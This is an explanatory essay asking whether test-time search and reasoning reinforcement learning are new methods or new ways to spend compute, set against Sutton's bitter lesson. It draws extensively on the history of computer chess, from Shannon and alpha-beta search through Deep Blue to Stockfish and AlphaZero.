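# Test-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning: new methods or new ways to spend compute?

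## What would make a technique a new method rather than a new way to spend compute?

Test-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning improve the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have driven much of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. In test-time search, a system generates several candidate answers, or several candidate steps toward one, and chooses among them. In reasoning reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for written reasoning that ends in a correct answer. A related technique, test-time training, adjusts the model on the problem it has to solve. Researchers disagree about whether these techniques are new methods or further ways of turning computing power into results, which would add to the evidence for the computer scientist Richard Sutton's older thesis, the "bitter lesson."

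### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the base model, for example through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely and penalized behavior less likely. In math and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no person has to judge it. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer.

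Developers use training compute (computing power) once, before a model's release, and test-time compute every time somebody asks it a question. A long chain of thought uses more test-time compute than a short one. For most of the past decade, performance gains came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. OpenAI had signaled the change in September 2024 with its o1 model, reporting in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and also with more time spent on each answer.

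Researchers track such gains with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two examples are the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad, and GPQA, a set of hard questions in physics, biology and chemistry.

For pretraining there is also a more regular measure. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources behind it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

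L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.
- C is the amount of compute (the same form works for model size or data).
- L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches however large C becomes.
- A is a constant that sets how far above the floor a small run lands.
- α is the exponent, which sets how fast the gap closes.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute. With an exponent that small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The law became influential anyway because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, it held over many orders of magnitude. Developers could train a few models with little compute and use the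 results to predict the loss of a model trained with far more.

### What Sutton argued

The older thesis comes from Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation had far outperformed methods that relied on human knowledge of a particular domain.

Sutton drew on four domains. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns which positions tend to win. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on hand-coded facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that searched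 for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, yet researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help for a while. But far more computation becomes available soon after the typical research project ends, and systems full of hand-built knowledge are poorly suited to using it. Two methods, search and learning, "seem to scale arbitrarily." Since Sutton wrote, rising budgets have added to the effect of falling prices. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year.

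The argument rests on historical cases that can be disputed. In notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen objects that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, also used some 8,000 features of chess positions, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. Nielsen adds that Sutton's "ultimately" has no date attached, so it gives little guidance on what will work best over the next five or ten years. Factoring large integers is a counterexample, since Nielsen notes that human insight into algorithms has brought far more progress there than faster chips have.

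Sutton's essay warns against building in human discoveries about a domain, in place of general methods that can make such discoveries themselves. Later summaries often turn this into a different claim. TypeSafe AI's *The Bitterest Lesson* (2026), a company blog post, says the lesson "states that compute beats algorithms." *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient machine learning, traces the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay and acknowledges that readers may have misinterpreted it. Such a reading is understandable, since Sutton did write that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation." But search and learning are algorithms that people had to invent, as are the statistical methods that won in speech and the self-play that won in Go, and Sutton counts them all as successes. A new algorithm that is general and can make use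 of more compute is therefore consistent with his thesis.

### Two meanings of scaling

Much of the quarrel over the new techniques turns on the word "scaling," which people use in two senses.

In the narrow sense, scaling means more pretraining compute, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more data, with everything else unchanged. This is what Kaplan and colleagues measured. Joy Buchanan, writing for Econlib in February 2026, also defines scaling as "making models larger and training them on more data with more compute," and concludes that further progress will also need algorithmic cleverness. A reader, Brent Buckner, commented that a call for better general learning algorithms "is in no way a refutation of the Bitter Lesson," and he is right based on the text of "The Bitter Lesson."

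In the broad sense, scaling means applying more compute to any general technique that can use it, including techniques nobody had thought of when the essay appeared. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term this way. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 what the scaling hypothesis is now that reinforcement learning matters so much, he answered that it was the same one as in 2017. He had called it "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis," and it was never about language models in particular.

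Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, divides the same history differently. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that an age of research follows. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do. That forecast is about the narrow sense, so it could come true and Amodei's hypothesis could still hold if research produced new general techniques that could use the compute.

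### Recipe, method and axis

To get past the word, it helps to write performance as a function:

P = F(R, C_pre, C_RL, C_test)

P is the score on some benchmark. R is the recipe, meaning everything about how developers build and run a system except the amount of compute they use, including the network's architecture, the training data and the procedure for producing an answer. The other three terms are the amounts of compute used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for answering each question.

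Researchers have begun to measure parts of this function. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess as a small, controllable stand-in for language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of the two stages. Over the range they fitted, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly constant amount to the score. That amount was larger for models pretrained on more games, so the terms of F interact.

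In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) considered pretraining and test-time compute together. To a standard scaling law based on model size and training data, they added a term for k, the number of answers sampled per question. They counted a question as solved if at least one of the k answers was right. Smaller models need less compute per answer, so a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. When the extra attempts were taken into account, the best use of a training budget shifted toward much smaller models trained on far more text. However, the models they tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, and a user would still need a way to pick the right answer out of the 70.

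A new method is a change to R that gives results the old R would not give at the same compute. Any of the three amounts of compute is a compute axis if raising it while holding R fixed improves P in a regular way.

A technique can be both a new method and a new way to spend compute. Suppose a chatbot answers every question in a single short pass, so its owner can't use spare compute at test time. An engineer then changes the system to draw 100 answers and have a checking program select one. This is a new method, though a very simple one, and it lets the owner use more compute next year by drawing 10,000 answers, without inventing anything else. The technique looks like a new method when we compare it with the single pass, and like scaling when we compare 100 draws with 10,000. OpenAI's report on o1 describes a larger change of the same type, which lets developers scale compute both in training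 and at test time.

Many new recipes open no new axis for spending compute. Gundlach and colleagues swapped individual components of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and found that most of the changes reduced training compute by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale they tested. These changes still count as new methods under the definition. Replacing the older LSTM architecture with the Transformer saved more compute at higher levels of performance. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute at a modest level of performance and about one twenty-ninth at a better level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this distinction using a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, where an innovation may raise the whole line or make it steeper.

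When a technique makes performance rise faster with compute, the credit can't be divided neatly between ideas and compute. The usual model treats capability as algorithm quality multiplied by training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this model for AI, citing evidence from Gundlach and colleagues. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability stalls if compute stops growing, however good the research. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers found such algorithms because compute was growing.

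### Four tests

Four questions follow from these definitions. None is decisive on its own, because a technique that helps at fixed compute, has regular returns and contains no domain knowledge is both a new method and an instance of the bitter lesson.

The matching test is whether the old recipe could have matched the result with more compute. The factor by which its compute would have to grow is the compute-equivalent gain, and the size of that gain matters more than a yes or no. With a scaling exponent of 0.050, a recipe that cut the loss by 30 percent would be worth about 1,250 times the compute, perhaps the difference between a run that a company can afford and one that nobody can. If the old recipe's loss has a floor, a technique that gets below it does something the old recipe could not have done with any amount of compute.

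The fixed-budget test holds compute constant and changes only the technique. This matters because a reasoning model that beats its predecessor has often had extra training and also writes far more tokens per question, so its gains may come from added compute rather than a better method. It is hard to decide what "the same compute" should include. Training happens once, but test-time compute is used on every question, so a technique that needs very little compute over a hundred questions can need a prohibitive amount over a billion. Roberts and colleagues address this by setting separate budgets for training and for answering.

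The next test is whether the returns follow a regular curve. If each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain, developers can plan around it, and the technique has become a way to spend compute. If the gains come once and then stop, they came from the change in method. A curve that fits well over one range of compute may not fit the next. Shen and colleagues, for example, derive their straight line as the early part of an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off.

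The last test, which comes from Sutton, is whether the technique builds in human knowledge of the domain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes such knowledge from focus. A system for predicting how proteins fold gains from working only on proteins, even if its builders need to know less and less about them. Likewise, training a model only on math problems makes it a specialist without telling it how to do math. A program that checks final answers adds little human knowledge, worked solutions by human experts used as training examples add more, and a hand-written list of proof strategies adds a lot. Pretraining is also hard to classify, since it consists largely of learning from what people have written. Sutton now wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital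 podcast episode, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

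## Was it brute force or chess knowledge that beat Kasparov?

Of Sutton's four examples, chess has the best measurements. Kasparov resigned the last game on May 11, 1997, giving IBM's Deep Blue the six-game match by 3.5 points to 2.5. Builders of chess machines had argued for decades over whether to rely on search or on human knowledge, and some of them ran experiments to measure how much each contributed.

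### Shannon's two types of program

The terms of the dispute go back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950). A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon calculated that a machine handling a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed looking a few moves ahead instead, then estimating which side stands better with a formula called an evaluation function. His example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available.

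A type A, or full-width, program examines every legal move and every reply to a fixed depth. A type B, or selective, program examines only promising moves, and it follows checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position settles. Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at a microsecond each, and the search might end halfway through an exchange of queens. Strong human players are far more selective. In an experiment by Adriaan de Groot, a chess master chose a move after considering just 44 positions.

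### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Both types choose moves by the minimax rule, which assumes that each side will play its best move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. Higher scores are better for White, so Black picks the reply with the lowest score. White's three moves are therefore worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. A deeper search starts from the last positions and works back to the current one, taking the lowest score where Black moves and the highest where White moves.

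The trouble is that the number of positions grows exponentially with search depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a search of d plies ends in about 35^d positions.

Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of these positions without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1. The first reply it tries to the second move leads to a score of −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse, so White will never choose this move, and the program can skip the other two replies. If the first reply it tries to the third move also scores below +1, the program evaluates five positions instead of nine and still picks the same move. The method is named after two numbers the program tracks during the search, alpha for the score White can already guarantee and beta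 for the score Black can already guarantee.

*From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997) explains that, in the best case, alpha-beta visits about the square root of the number of positions that plain minimax visits. This is because one good reply is enough to reject a bad move, but the program must check every answer to that reply to be sure it works, so only every other ply branches fully.

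| Depth in plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 35 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,225 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 43,000 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.5 million |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 1.8 billion |

Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a 12-ply search would take more than 500 years without pruning and about nine seconds with ideal pruning.

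Alpha-beta saves more work when the program tries good moves first. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, notes that it saves nothing if the program tries the worst moves first. Programs therefore start with captures, moves that worked in similar positions, and the best move from a shallower search. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, good ordering cuts the growth per ply from 30–40 to about 6, close to the theoretical limit.

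So "brute force" in chess depends on a very valuable algorithmic idea, alpha-beta, which lets the same computer look about twice as far ahead. Alpha-beta contains no knowledge of chess, and a programmer could use it unchanged for checkers.

### The turn to full-width search

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, Shannon didn't know about alpha-beta when he wrote, and most early programmers shared his preference for type B. Course notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe some of the first attempts. Alan Turing simulated a program by hand that followed only captures, and it lost to a weak player. A type A program at Los Alamos needed 12 minutes to search four plies on a 6-by-6 board. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur.

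Selective programs often discarded good moves. Shannon had warned that leaving a piece open to capture may look terrible but be very strong. The weakness was hard to fix because a rule that reliably tells such moves from blunders needs much of the judgment the programmers were trying to produce.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) divides computer chess researchers into an "emulation camp," which wanted computers to play as people do, and an "engineering camp," which didn't care how people play. The engineering camp became dominant in the 1970s, when it became clear that a program's rating rose almost linearly with its search depth. Northwestern University's Chess 4.0 and its successors ran on faster and faster computers and passed expert level in 1979. Even Blitz, which began as a selective program, switched to full-width search once its author, Robert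 Hyatt, could run it on a Cray supercomputer.

These programs kept one of Shannon's type B ideas. At the end of the fixed-depth search, they followed captures until the position was quiet, a simple rule called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Four extra plies can multiply the number of positions by up to a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by two to four. By the matching test, quiescence search therefore gives a compute-equivalent gain of perhaps 250 to 500.

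### Belle and the price of a ply

In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories began building Belle, a computer that could only play chess. By 1980 its special circuits examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. That year Belle won the world computer championship in a playoff against Chaos, one of the last selective programs. Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls the playoff perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. In 1982 the $17,000 Belle beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer.

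Thompson also used Belle to measure how much an extra ply improves play. In 1982, one copy of Belle played another that searched one ply less, with 20 games for each pair of depths between three and eight plies. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking with depth. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score just under 76 percent. A year later, Condon and Thompson ran a 300-game tournament among versions that searched up to nine plies. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply, and the gains seemed to get smaller from about the sixth ply on. Regan places the slowdown a little later, beyond the seventh.

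These figures come from a summary that the programmer Ernst Heinz posted in the newsgroup thread *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999). Heinz cautions that neither experiment was statistically significant. Twenty games can barely show which player is better, and measuring a 70-point difference with confidence takes about 500 games. In a 1997 test of another program, with 80 games per match, the deeper version's winning margin grew at higher depths. Heinz concluded that nobody had yet proved that returns diminish.

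The tests established that programs could use more compute to play better by searching deeper. Each additional ply meant examining about six times as many positions and added roughly 200 rating points, so a team with a faster machine could expect a stronger player without any new ideas about chess.

### HiTech, or knowledge at speed

Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to combine brute force with chess knowledge. Its machine, HiTech, searched about 120,000 positions a second, using 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board. It also had a much richer evaluation function than its brute-force rivals. In 1988 HiTech became the first machine with a recognized rating above 2400, the level of an international master.

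To find out what the knowledge contributed, the group made a reduced version, LoTech, which evaluated material, the central placement of pieces and pawn structure but ignored king safety and other finer points. HiTech and LoTech played 1,056 games at depths from four to nine plies, and Hyatt posted the table of results in Arsenault's thread. When both searched to the same depth, HiTech scored 12 points out of 16 at four, five and six plies, 13 at seven, and 13.5 at eight and nine. At least within that range, deeper search did not make the knowledge redundant.

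LoTech could still make up the difference by searching deeper. At five plies it matched HiTech at four, and at nine it roughly matched HiTech at seven. The extra knowledge was therefore worth one or two plies of search, which means examining roughly 6 to 36 times as many positions. This range is only a rough estimate because each match had just 16 games. It also somewhat overstates the value of knowledge, because the experiment fixed the search depth and ignored the extra time that a richer evaluation takes.

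The experiments led to opposite forecasts in two 1990 papers, both co-written by Murray Campbell. Regan quotes Berliner's team as concluding that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues predicted that a machine a thousand times faster than theirs would have a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record.

### How Deep Blue worked

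Hsu and colleagues had built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied. Deep Thought beat one ten months later. It searched 750,000 positions a second, but it also followed a line further wherever one side had only a single good reply. Its designers called this technique singular extension and wrote that it had ended the reign of "pure brute force."

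Three of them then joined IBM and began work on a successor. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) credits the machine's success to factors including a single-chip chess search engine, massive parallelism, a strong emphasis on search extensions and a complex evaluation function.

The 1997 Deep Blue had 30 processors that controlled 480 chess chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips handled the last four and the quiescence search. The processors handled less than one percent of the positions, but they controlled two-thirds of the depth, where most of the selective search took place. They could extend forcing lines to about 40 plies, while ordinary lines stopped at about 12. Deep Blue was therefore a brute-force program (Shannon's type A) with a great deal of selective search (type B) added.

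Deep Blue's chips contained a lot of chess knowledge. The most detailed part of the evaluation took up nearly half of each chip's core and scored pins, passed pawns, trapped pieces, control of squares and many other features. For a king that had not yet castled, it computed separate safety scores for castling on either side and for staying in the center, then weighted them by how easy castling would be. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped improve the evaluation, and the team changed some of its weights between games of the match.

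Deep Blue's team emphasized chess knowledge because the machine had lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote. For the rematch, the team decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip and to treat speed as secondary. They could have made the machine two to four times faster by improving the software further, but they worked on chess knowledge instead.

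### Does the evidence support Sutton?

Sutton is right that the machine needed massive search. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version with chips on only one workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project. Hsu put its strength at a little over 2700, enough for the world's top ten but short of Kasparov's 2815. The full machine had about the same chess knowledge and many times the computing power, and its result in the match corresponded to a rating of about 2875. Six games are far too few to establish that rating, but the smaller version probably would not have been the favorite against Kasparov.

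Chess knowledge mattered too. During testing, a hardware fault slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the best commercial program on a personal computer. At that speed, it won all ten games it played against two top commercial programs. This looks like the fixed-budget test, with positions per second about equal and only the quality of the search and evaluation different.

But the compute was not equal. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the work a chip did on one position. Even the slowed chip was doing the equivalent of 7 to 14 billion instructions a second, while the 180-megahertz processor it played against could execute a few hundred million. IBM's special hardware let Deep Blue examine more positions and also apply far more knowledge to each one, so compute can't be counted only on the side of search when asking whether search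 or knowledge won.

Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, enough to search a little over three plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, speed alone should have raised its rating from around 2600 to around 3200. It reached perhaps 2875, even with the added chess knowledge, so extrapolating linearly from the self-play experiments overestimated the gain against the best humans. As Regan observes, the result fell between the two forecasts made in 1990.

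Sutton's account therefore fits the whole period better than it fits the match. Full-width search displaced the programs that imitated human selection, and no amount of hand-coded chess knowledge brought a slow program near the world title. But the engineers who had prioritized speed found in 1996 that they needed more chess knowledge, and they added it by hand. Sutton could answer that such knowledge helps in the short run but is superseded later. The 1997 match can't settle that, since it shows only what was needed with that year's hardware.

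### Was it a general strategy?

In his essay, Sutton writes that researchers who favored methods based on human knowledge responded to Kasparov's defeat by saying that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy or the way people played chess.

Their second point is true, and Hsu and colleagues had said as much about Deep Thought. Regan notes that computer chess began partly as a way to learn about the human mind, and a machine that examines 40 billion positions per move is a disappointment for that purpose. But the point is a weak objection to the engineering. Computers are good at different things than people are, which is why Shannon had advised against designing the strategy "in our own image."

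The complaint about generality is stronger. Deep Blue's chips could play only chess, and its evaluation function would not have worked for another game. Go seemed to confirm the complaint. In the preface to a book on computer chess, Thompson (1990) mentioned the hope that Go would become the fruit fly of artificial intelligence "where chess has failed." The book's editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, expected Go to resist the search methods that had worked in chess and to need "more of a knowledge-based approach." Even Hsu, writing after the victory over Kasparov, thought Go might remain well beyond computers for some time.

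They were right that Deep Blue's methods would not carry over to Go, but wrong about what would replace them. The programs that eventually beat the best Go players used a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search, with an evaluation learned largely from self-play. Parts of the chess work were still useful for other problems. For example, Marsland and Björnsson report that iterative deepening, in which a program searches to one ply, then two, then three, spread from chess to theorem proving. Search was a general strategy in the sense Sutton needs, since it turned computation into better decisions in both games, but in Go this required a new algorithm as well as faster computers.

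## How much of chess progress came from hardware and how much from software?

Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue. By 2021 the best of them, Stockfish, had a rating of about 3550, more than 650 points above the highest any human has reached. Estimates of how much of the progress came from better software range from about an eighth to two-thirds.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the lowest estimate of software's share. In its history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ratings rose by 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. Differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including software. But programs and computers improved over the same years, so this correlation may credit computing power with gains that came from software.

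Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the improvement in chess programs, which had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades. On equivalent hardware, the program Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used a Swedish rating list that switched in 2008 to computers with four times as many processor cores, each twice as fast. The average program gained 120 points. Grace called the estimates "very noisy," and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the overall finding "with low confidence."

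### Swapping old and new

Old chess programs still run, so researchers can do better than compare trends. They can put a new program on old hardware, or an old program on new hardware, and let the two play. In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of both experiments:

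- Leave the old program on its original computer, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
- Leave the new program on its own computer, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

The answers can differ because programmers write for the computers they have. A technique that helps only in a very deep search would have been useless on a 1995 PC, so nobody in 1995 had a reason to invent it. Christiano therefore divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Slowing down the new program measures the improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. Speeding up the old program measures that improvement and the adaptation together. This second experiment is the one that gives the compute-equivalent gain.

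In Christiano's illustrative example, the new program can win with 1 percent of the old computer's power, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to win. Software would then have improved by a factor of 100 at the old task, and adaptation to the new hardware would account for the other factor of 100.

Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that came from large computers, such as tables of solved endgames and learned rules of thumb, if producing it took more compute than earlier programmers had available. Otherwise the experiment would count some hardware progress as human ingenuity.

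### A modern program at 1990s speeds

Hippke (2020) had already run a version of the first experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang*. He had Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with a hand-written evaluation function, play slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He slowed it by limiting the number of positions it could search, then matched each limit to the speed of an old processor. At the speed of a good 1997 home computer, Stockfish 8 was still rated about 3000. It dropped to Kasparov's level, about 2850, only at the speed of a 486 processor sold in 1994.

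Hippke called the gap a hardware overhang, meaning enough computing power was available but the software was too poor to use it. He estimated the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke revised the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of general speed ratings. The programs people actually ran on home computers reached that level around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. Hippke warned that the match between search speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few.

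His measurements also show how unevenly compute pays off:

| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Cutting the search from 17.5 million positions to 1.1 million, a factor of 16, lowered the rating by 97 points, while a 16-fold cut from 137,000 positions lowered it by 739. The average of 242 points per tenfold increase is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular program would gain from a faster computer.

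On this scale, Stockfish 8 needed roughly 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, while Deep Blue examined about 40 billion. The comparison is loose because these ratings come from games between programs and may not match human ratings. Games between versions of one program also exaggerate the differences between them. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, reported a similar problem with ordinary rating lists in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess. The gaps between programs shrank by about a third when he measured the programs against Leela Chess Zero, which plays in a very different style, and he concluded that the progress was "real but overstated."

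A direct match between an old program and a new one measures software progress without relying on a rating scale. Roman Zhukov posted one in 2020 in the TalkChess thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*. Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, had about two and a half minutes per move and examined 275 million positions. A 2020 version of Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation, had about a tenth of a second and examined 187,000. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11. Both programs ran on the same type of processor core, so 15 years of software progress were worth more than a factor of 1,000 in compute at that level of play.

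### An old program on a modern computer

The reverse experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first wanted to use Fritz, the strongest commercial program of 1997, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. He settled on Rebel 6.0, from the mid-1990s, which needed an adapter so slow that he had to give the engine an extra second to keep it from losing on time.

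Rebel played 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish and lost them all. This shows that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much, because a rating difference is calculated from the share of points each side scores, and Rebel scored none. Slowing Stockfish until the games were close would have made the difference measurable, but it would have repeated the first experiment.

Hippke then compared two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Software improvements were therefore equivalent to about five doublings of compute, while faster hardware provided about three.

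Hippke also calculated the shares of hardware and software in rating points. An eightfold speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That was half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list based on games against many opponents, but 30 percent of the 631-point gap in tests where Stockfish versions played each other. He concluded that software explained 50 to 70 percent of the progress. He tested only one family of programs, in games of 30 seconds or less.

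Kai Laskos covered a longer period, starting in 1987, with five leading programs. In *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, another TalkChess thread, he estimated that the best program gained 280 points between 1987 and 1994, 150 of them from faster processors. Vincent Lejeune later summarized the full 30 years as a gain of about 1,800 points, 1,200 from software and 600 from hardware. If both figures are right, software accounted for a larger share of the gains after 1994 than before.

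### Better software or better-adapted software?

These experiments answer only part of Christiano's question, because nobody has cleanly measured the same pair of programs in both directions. Some results suggest that programs are adapted to their hardware. Hippke's gap shrank on computers from the 386 era, which are too slow for any program to search much. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow processors and needed about twice the compute to reach a rating of 3000.

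But newer versions of Stockfish are much stronger than older ones even when they search few positions, which suggests that they didn't merely adapt to bigger computers. John Kominek (2025), in the TalkChess thread *The future of computer chess*, compared five versions at equal numbers of positions per move and found a large advantage for newer versions even at about 65,000. At that setting, replacing the oldest version with the newest gained far more than giving the oldest version the equivalent of 20 years of faster hardware. The largest gain from doubling the search also rose, from 100 points for the oldest version to 319 for the newest, though the newest gained that much only when it searched very few positions.

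One reason may be that programmers judge each change by running thousands of very fast games, and a very fast game on a modern processor involves about as many positions as a slow game on an old one. A participant in the thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* argued that such testing had already tuned modern programs for old computers.

A harder objection is that better hardware made the better software possible. In the 2025 TalkChess discussion, Thorsten Czub argued that genuine software progress should fit into the 64 kilobytes of program memory that a chess computer had around 1990. Ronald de Man replied that programmers in the 1980s also had an unfair advantage over Turing in 1948, so by that standard there had never been any software progress. De Man's argument is stronger, at least for the period since 2005, because the version of Stockfish that beat Fruit used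 little memory and would have run on a PC of Fruit's time.

It's less clear that anyone could have written that version of Stockfish in 2005. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, recalled in the same discussion that Christophe Theron kept his program Chess Tiger on top for about two years by testing it in 800-game runs on two old Pentiums. The Stockfish team now tests on what Kominek calls effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most users run the program on laptops and phones. Kominek describes the relationship between hardware and software as a "causal loop" and doubts that anyone can fully divide the credit.

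### How chess knowledge came back

Part of the software gain came from more selective search, which Shannon had wanted in 1950. In Zhukov's match, Fruit searched to an average nominal depth of about 19 plies, and Stockfish searched to about 16 while examining one 1,500th as many positions. Each additional ply multiplied the number of positions by about 2.8 for Fruit and 2.1 for Stockfish, compared with about 6 for well-ordered alpha-beta search. Programs reach such low numbers by looking less deeply at moves that seem unpromising, and by 2020 programs described as "brute force" were ignoring most of the tree.

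*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that was given the rules of chess but no other chess knowledge. By playing against itself, it trained a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind (2018) later gave these search speeds as 60,000 and roughly 60 million.

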